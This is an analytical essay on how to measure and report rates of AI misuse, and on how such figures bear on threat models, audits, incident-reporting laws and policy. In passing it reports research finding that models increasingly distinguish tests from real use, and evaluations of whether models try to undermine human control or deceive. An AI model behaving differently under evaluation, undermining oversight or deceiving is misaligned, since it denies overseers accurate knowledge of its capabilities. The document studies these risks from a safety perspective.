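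The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the average score in each cluster had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The disagreements are more useful, because they show where the classifiers go wrong. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

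This check assumes the Claude model's scores are correct, so it can't reveal misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed. A correlation between clusters also doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity needed to correct a rate.

But Clio can find misuse that a random sample of conversations would miss. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so a reviewer reading one would have labelled it harmless. Only the pattern across accounts revealed a coordinated operation, which Anthropic then banned. A company that publishes a rate per conversation should also report how many accounts it has linked to coordinated operations.

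Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio adds to this problem by normally discarding clusters from only a few accounts to protect privacy. Anthropic switches that protection off for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges that reassurance by studying how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. The risk comes from the text of the summaries, so it is a weak argument against publishing a rate, since a figure such as 0.04% of conversations contains no information about any one user.

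### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI has shown that a company can publish a rate for rare and sensitive behaviour, although its figures concern mental health and not misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
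| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the first row corresponds to about 560,000 people a week and each of the others to about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

Each figure has a unit, a period and a denominator, but the two columns are not always comparable. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

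OpenAI published no confidence intervals or error rates for these estimates. It warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results, and that its estimates "may change materially". If its system wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, uncorrected false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points in the first row. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases, but doesn't say how many. It also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, but this doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified users in distress.

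The post gives no equivalent shares for fraud or hacking. Those would be harder to estimate because people in distress often describe how they feel, while fraudsters have good reason to hide what they are doing.

### Misuse that the sample can't reach

Reviewers can't always tell what a user intends, because offenders often make innocent-looking requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has the same limitation. The company should therefore publish a range, as with images that reviewers can't classify. If 200 of the 1,000 flagged conversations were unclear, in addition to the 300 confirmed violations, the flagged group would contain between 30,000 and 50,000 violations.

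Offenders who split a job between services may send each company only harmless requests. More careful labelling by any one company won't reveal this misuse. The companies would have to share information about accounts, which raises privacy problems.

Some traffic never enters the sample. Under "zero data retention" agreements, an AI company doesn't keep a business customer's conversations, and the published Clio results leave out business customers. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million conversations can't be sampled. If the violation rate in the other 80 million is 0.04%, they contain 32,000 violations. If the rate in the missing 20 million is between zero and 0.2%, five times as high, the total is between 32,000 and 72,000. Business customers may well misuse AI less than the public does, but criminals sometimes get into their accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards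 with our customers* (2026) mentions attempted misuse that involved stolen business credentials.

Anthropic has announced a system that is meant to catch misuse spread over many requests while keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. It entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). A similar arrangement could also measure the prevalence of misuse. The customer's system would draw and label a random sample of conversations and send back only the counts. Customers would have to agree, and somebody would have to check the labels without removing the conversations from the customer's storage.

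No company can measure misuse of open-weight models that people run privately. Developers of these models publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer receives no logs. The developer therefore has no list of conversations to sample, and download counts, such as those for image models on Civitai, can't replace one.

This gap also affects the misuse rates of companies that do keep logs. Suppose 10,000 scammers use a commercial chatbot, and stricter enforcement drives half of them to a downloaded model. The company's misuse rate falls by about half, although the same number of people are running scams. Surveys of offenders or police examination of seized computers could show which tools people have moved to, but would give much rougher estimates than a sample of logs. A company that publishes a falling rate should say that it can't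 rule out such a shift.

### How outsiders could check a rate

An outside evaluator could test a company's figure without publishing any conversations. The evaluator could compare the list the company samples from with billing or server records to see whether any traffic is missing. The evaluator could also choose the random numbers that select the sample, so that the company couldn't pick convenient conversations, and then relabel part of the sample without seeing the company's labels.

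The most informative test would be to plant known violations. Suppose an evaluator uses test accounts to hold 200 conversations that clearly break the rules, and the classifier flags 150 of them. Its sensitivity is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 80%. Dividing the 30,000 flagged violations by that sensitivity again gives a total of 40,000, but the range is now about 37,000 to 44,000 instead of 30,000 to 86,000. The narrower range is valid only if the planted conversations are as hard to detect as real ones. An evaluator who writes obvious requests for malware will overestimate the classifier's sensitivity.

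Until recently, outsiders were unlikely to get the access they would need. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few agreed categories, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

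Outside review can still leave readers without much of the evidence, as an early example shows. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. The assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. A misuse rate would help competitors much less, so there would be less reason to redact it.

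OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) made the same criticism but welcomed the choice of evaluators.

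The first projects also focus on models "during training and internal use", as OpenAI wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project is meant to measure misuse, so neither would show how many customers use ChatGPT for fraud.

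However, some of the terms would suit an audit of a misuse rate. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A similar rule would let an auditor report that a company had refused to show which traffic it left out of its sample.

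### What a common standard would have to fix

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. There are also no standards for reporting misuse rates. The Hiroshima AI reporting framework provides a shared format for reporting on AI risk in general, but its questions are too open to produce comparable numbers. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, one organisation lists "frequency of flagged outputs" among its measures and refers readers to its other publications for some of the details.

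A standard for misuse would need to fix at least the following:

- **The acts.** Companies have different rules on matters such as sexual fiction. A common list should start with acts that are illegal almost everywhere, such as fraud and the production of CSAM, and should separate attempts from requests that the model answered.
- **The unit and period.** Every company could publish the share of conversations in a given week and the share of accounts active in that week.
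- **The coverage.** Each rate should come with the share of traffic that the sample could reach, divided into free, paid and business use.
- **The uncertainty.** Companies should publish the number of items reviewed and confirmed in each group, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves.
- **Changes of definition.** When the rules change, the company should calculate the rate under both versions for one period. Readers could then separate a change like YouTube's new gambling rules from a change in behaviour.

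Even with these measures, a careless company could look better than one that searches hard. If two services have the same true rate of misuse, but one company detects 90% of violations and the other only 30%, the first will report an uncorrected rate three times as high. An independent body could prevent this by planting the same test conversations on both services and publishing the share that each company finds. It would have to keep the conversations secret and replace them regularly, because a company that knew them could train its detectors to recognise the test.

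## Using the figures in threat models and policy

Even a well-measured misuse rate is useful only for decisions that would change if the rate changed, and many decisions need a different number. A school district needs prevalence to plan counselling for pupils targeted with fake nudes, but incidence to judge whether a prevention programme works. A hotline deciding how many analysts to hire needs the number of reports it will receive, including duplicates and mistakes, because analysts have to process those too. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) note in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* that a single viral meme in 2023 gave NCMEC its first day with a million reports. That surge is good evidence of how much capacity a hotline needs, even though it reveals little about how common abuse is.

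### What goes into a threat model

A threat model sets out who might misuse a system, how, how often and with what harm. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of cyberattacks, each with four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They estimated the harm twice, once from attackers who make little or no use of AI and once from attackers who use it. The difference between the two estimates is the harm that AI adds. To value a safeguard, an analyst also needs to know the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent.

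Prevalence estimates help set the number of attackers and attempts in a threat model. A count of victims can replace separate estimates of attackers, attempts and success rate, because it counts the attempts that succeeded. But even a perfect count of cloned-voice frauds wouldn't show how many would have happened without AI, or how many frauds a delay on large bank transfers would prevent.

Better counts would help these models where they are weakest, in estimating quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one model, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The experts differed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a number of attacks has no upper limit. The researchers advise against using their exact results for decisions yet.

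*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would add $15 billion of harm through business email compromise and similar deception. The estimate multiplies the number of attacks without AI by an assumed 15% increase in attempts, an assumed 20% success rate for those extra attempts, and the harm per success. Any error in the starting count therefore changes the result proportionally. Correcting a count that was ten times too high would reduce the estimate to $1.5 billion, and correcting one that was ten times too low would raise it to $150 billion. Past counts would also be a poor guide to future attacks if, as the paper warns may happen, the volume of attacks comes to depend on what AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are.

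### When a tenfold error changes the choice

Suppose a government can afford one of two safeguards. The first would prevent 5% of cloned-voice frauds, which cost victims an average of $5,000 each. The second would cut by a tenth the risk of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a regional power grid and does $100 billion of damage.

With 100,000 fraud victims a year, the first safeguard saves $25 million a year. If the chance of a grid attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected damage is $100 million a year, and the second safeguard saves $10 million of that. Under these assumptions, the government should choose the first safeguard. The table shows which safeguard saves more under other assumptions.

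| Fraud victims a year | Saved by the fraud safeguard | Grid attack 1 in 10,000 a year (saves $1 million) | Grid attack 1 in 1,000 a year (saves $10 million) | Grid attack 1 in 100 a year (saves $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.5 million | Fraud | Grid | Grid |
| 100,000 | $25 million | Fraud | Fraud | Grid |
| 1 million | $250 million | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud |

If the grid risk is 1 in 10,000, the choice stays the same even if the estimated number of fraud victims is ten times too high or too low. At 1 in 1,000, the choice changes if the true number is a tenth of the estimate, and at 1 in 100 it changes if the true number is ten times the estimate.

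The government therefore doesn't need an exact count of fraud victims. If the grid risk is 1 in 1,000, the two safeguards are equally good at 40,000 victims a year, so a survey that put the number between 60,000 and 150,000 would be enough to choose between them. Money for a more precise survey would be better spent on studying the grid risk, where a tenfold error matters just as much and there may be no past cases to count.

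The calculation treats a $100 billion loss as 100 times as bad as a $1 billion loss. A government that especially wants to avoid ruinous losses would give the grid more weight.

### Why zero cases is weak evidence about catastrophes

A company that samples its traffic and finds nobody building a weapon might conclude that the risk is negligible. If a share *p* of conversations involves such misuse, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

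upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no cases in a million conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that is 300 cases a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, reviewers would have to find no cases in 300 million conversations, which is three days of traffic. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles from 300 cases a day to 600. Stratified sampling lowers the limit only for misuse that the company's classifier can detect.

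Whether 300 a day is reassuring depends on the harm. It would be a remarkably low number of attempts to write a phishing email, but an alarming number of conversations in which a model gives competent help with a pathogen, even though most of the people involved would probably never make anything.

The same rule applies to time. If four years pass without an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people, the average rate could still be as high as three attacks in four years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which it doesn't with AI. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, the absence of such attacks with the predecessor is almost no evidence about the new model.

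### Capability tests and trials with novices

The safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks mostly don't use prevalence. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Murray and colleagues describe the usual approach as if-then rules, under which a company adds certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers such capability thresholds.

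This approach has a big advantage over counting, because a company can run the tests before release, when there is no misuse to count. But Murray and colleagues argue that it doesn't measure risk. A company can report that its model crossed a threshold and that it added safeguards, but not how much harm the safeguards prevent. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

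A trial with novices gets closer to measuring what AI adds. Researchers randomly give some novices access to the model and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete the same task. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24 points. The model may have made no difference, or it may have raised the success rate from 10% to 34%. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 385 people in each group.

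According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This caution seems right for a harm of this size, and no count of past misuse could have replaced the companies' judgement.

### Asking experts

Where neither counts nor tests exist, analysts ask experts. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026. Asked about the most urgent risks, 78% named election interference with deepfake video, 46% named cyberattacks and 46% named non-consensual deepfake imagery. (A heading in the article says that experts put voice-cloning fraud first, which contradicts the text below it.)

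The counts from the 2024 elections, by contrast, showed few widely seen AI fakes. Both results could be right. Experts may call a rare event urgent because it would do great damage or because they expect it to become common. But the experts' result also depends on who took part. Loth and colleagues accepted only people with recent work on AI-driven disinformation, who were likely to worry about elections. A panel of bank fraud investigators might well have put voice cloning first.

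The researchers contacted 454 people directly and about 12% responded, though some participants may have received the survey from a colleague. None of the 54 participants was based in Africa or Latin America. The interval for each of the 46% results runs from about 33% to 60%, so the survey can't rank the risks below election interference. Loth and colleagues state that they measured perceptions, not impacts.

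The experts also disagreed about remedies. More of them chose government regulation as the most effective measure than any other option (30%), but 15% called it the least effective. When respondents ranked five measures from 1 to 5, the average ranks all fell between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the 3 that would result from no agreement. A policymaker could use the survey to find risks worth investigating, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

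Workshops can provide more detail about how misuse works. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held six-hour sessions with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Participants in all five fields thought AI helps both attackers and defenders, but expected attackers to benefit first. Such workshops are useful for building a threat model because they can identify steps that AI could make faster or cheaper, but they don't provide any numbers for it.

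### Figures in political debate

Several weak figures have reached legislators and ministers. They include the figure of eight million deepfakes behind the UK's plan to test detection tools, the share of deepfakes that are pornographic, as quoted in the Northern Ireland Assembly, and the inflated NCMEC total in a US senator's letter.

None of these uses depended much on how large the figures were. Detection tools need testing whether people shared 800,000 deepfakes or 80 million. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent harms that person, whatever share of deepfakes is pornographic. The senator was asking for information, and a smaller total would have justified most of the same questions.

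Other measures have no prevalence figure in their legal text. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with the legislature's reasons for acting, which refer to what advanced AI might become capable of, including help with hacking and biological attacks, and cite no count of misuse. In the EU, bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that produce CSAM and on those that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the bans cover systems designed for the purpose and systems whose lack of reasonable safeguards makes such images foreseeable and reproducible. A regulator can apply that test without knowing how many such images people have made.

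The number matters more when a government decides how much to spend. For example, a disputed estimate put the number of trafficking victims in the UK at 10,000 to 13,000, while the critics' alternative model suggested 5,600. Parliament would have had reason to outlaw modern slavery even at the lower figure, but a government planning a shelter place for every victim would then have needed only about half as many places.

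### What incident-reporting laws will produce

New laws in the EU and California already require AI companies to tell governments about serious incidents, and a New York law will do so from January 2027.

| Duty | Applies from | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU, the most advanced general-purpose models | Already in force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
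| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The dates for California come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the EU deadlines come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

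The American laws will produce very few reports, because they cover only extreme events. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 total $893 million, which would fall short of the $1 billion threshold even if they had all come from a single incident.

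Under California's definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model at each step, the attack doesn't meet that part of the definition, however much damage it does. Companies must also report certain other events, such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition leaves out AI's ability to spread disinformation.

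The EU's definition is broader. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This could bring in many more cases, although companies will first have to learn of the harm and connect it to their model.

None of these duties is likely to yield a rate. California's emergency services office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York's new AI office will do so from 2028. Neither law requires companies to report how many users or conversations they had, so the totals will have no denominator. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders can't recount them under a different definition.

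The totals can still serve as a warning, because even a single confirmed case would matter, as it would with meningitis on a campus. A total of zero would show very little about everyday misuse, since nobody has to report it.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a state office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could ask companies how many conversations they monitored and what share they could review. This power probably doesn't extend to ordinary fraud, because the law is about catastrophic risk.

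### Carnegie's proposals for measuring change

The strongest argument for measuring before legislating comes from *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It reviewed 86 papers on the harms of generative AI to the flow of information. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off experiments or surveys on narrow topics. The paper warns that policy made without measurement may miss the worst problems or make things worse. One of its authors investigates misuse at OpenAI but took part in a personal capacity.

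They held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers, which produced four questions for any study of AI's effects:

- How will it reliably detect that someone used AI?
- What is the baseline, meaning the situation before AI, against which it will measure change?
- Is the system under study controlled, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else affects the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

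Courts could ask everyone involved in a case whether and how they used AI, which would avoid the need for a detector. For scams, researchers could concentrate on fake audio or video of someone the victim knows, because the victim can check afterwards whether the real person made the call. Fraud losses from before generative AI also provide a baseline for comparison.

Lai and colleagues' proposal for CSAM has fared less well. They considered policing it a relatively controlled system, and suggested comparing the volume of material reported to NCMEC before and after generative AI, along with success in finding and rescuing children. Amazon's million mistaken reports came in the same year, and the comparison would have counted them as an effect of AI. The rescue figures would have been less distorted, since false matches don't increase the number of children rescued.

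The paper, though written by researchers who specialise in measurement, also makes an error of the kind it warns about by repeating a figure without its definition. It describes all 14,678 videos in Deeptrace's 2019 count as showing a woman's face on another person's body, but Deeptrace counted every kind of deepfake video it found.

### Acting on weak figures

Supporters of early action argue that waiting for better figures harms victims. A good survey or a series of comparable counts takes years, and in the meantime people go on losing money or finding fake nudes of themselves. Victim counts also tend to be too low, so a government that insists on firm numbers will be slowest to act on the best-hidden offences. Models improve so quickly that a sound figure may describe a problem that has already changed.

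Those who want sound figures before acting reply that money and police time are limited, so a false alarm about one kind of abuse takes help away from victims of another. Laws and detection systems are hard to remove once they exist, and a scanner that flags innocent people does harm every day. Much of the data comes from companies that sell protection, which gives them influence over public budgets. Errors also damage trust when they are exposed and can lead people to overcorrect, as Pfefferkorn did after the problem with Amazon's reports came to light.

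Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed. They don't say which error is worse, but that depends on what the measure costs. Suppose there are between 2,000 and 50,000 cases a year, each case does $20,000 of harm, and a measure would prevent a tenth of them.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Loss from acting for a year if there are 2,000 cases | Loss from waiting a year if there are 50,000 cases |
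|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $6 million | $90 million |
| $90 million | $86 million | $10 million |

Waiting for a better count of misuse is far riskier than adopting the cheap measure now. The expensive measure is riskier to adopt now than to delay, so it is probably worth paying for a year of measurement first.

The record mostly supports acting early when a step would do little harm or be easy to reverse. X restricted Grok's image generation on 8 January 2026, the last day covered by the two largest counts of its output, so neither count could have prompted the decision. Smaller counts and individual cases were enough to prompt it. The Senate's inquiry into reports of child abuse relied partly on a bad total, but it also got Amazon to admit that nearly all of the company's reports were wrong. The inquiry did little harm and helped to correct the total.

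Reliable figures matter most when people divide a fixed budget. A company that believed AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks might have bought tools to detect AI-written malware before it patched its software, although Mandiant and Verizon both found that attackers most often got in through software flaws. No one has documented how much money such claims have misdirected, but that is only weak evidence that the amount is small, because organisations rarely record what they would otherwise have bought.

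Governments that act early can still collect the baseline Lai and colleagues ask for if they do so soon enough. The EU's ban on "nudifier" systems is only days old. Surveying people in early 2027 about when someone last made a sexual fake of them could give a rough rate for the months before the ban. Some people would get the date wrong, and more would with each year the survey was delayed.
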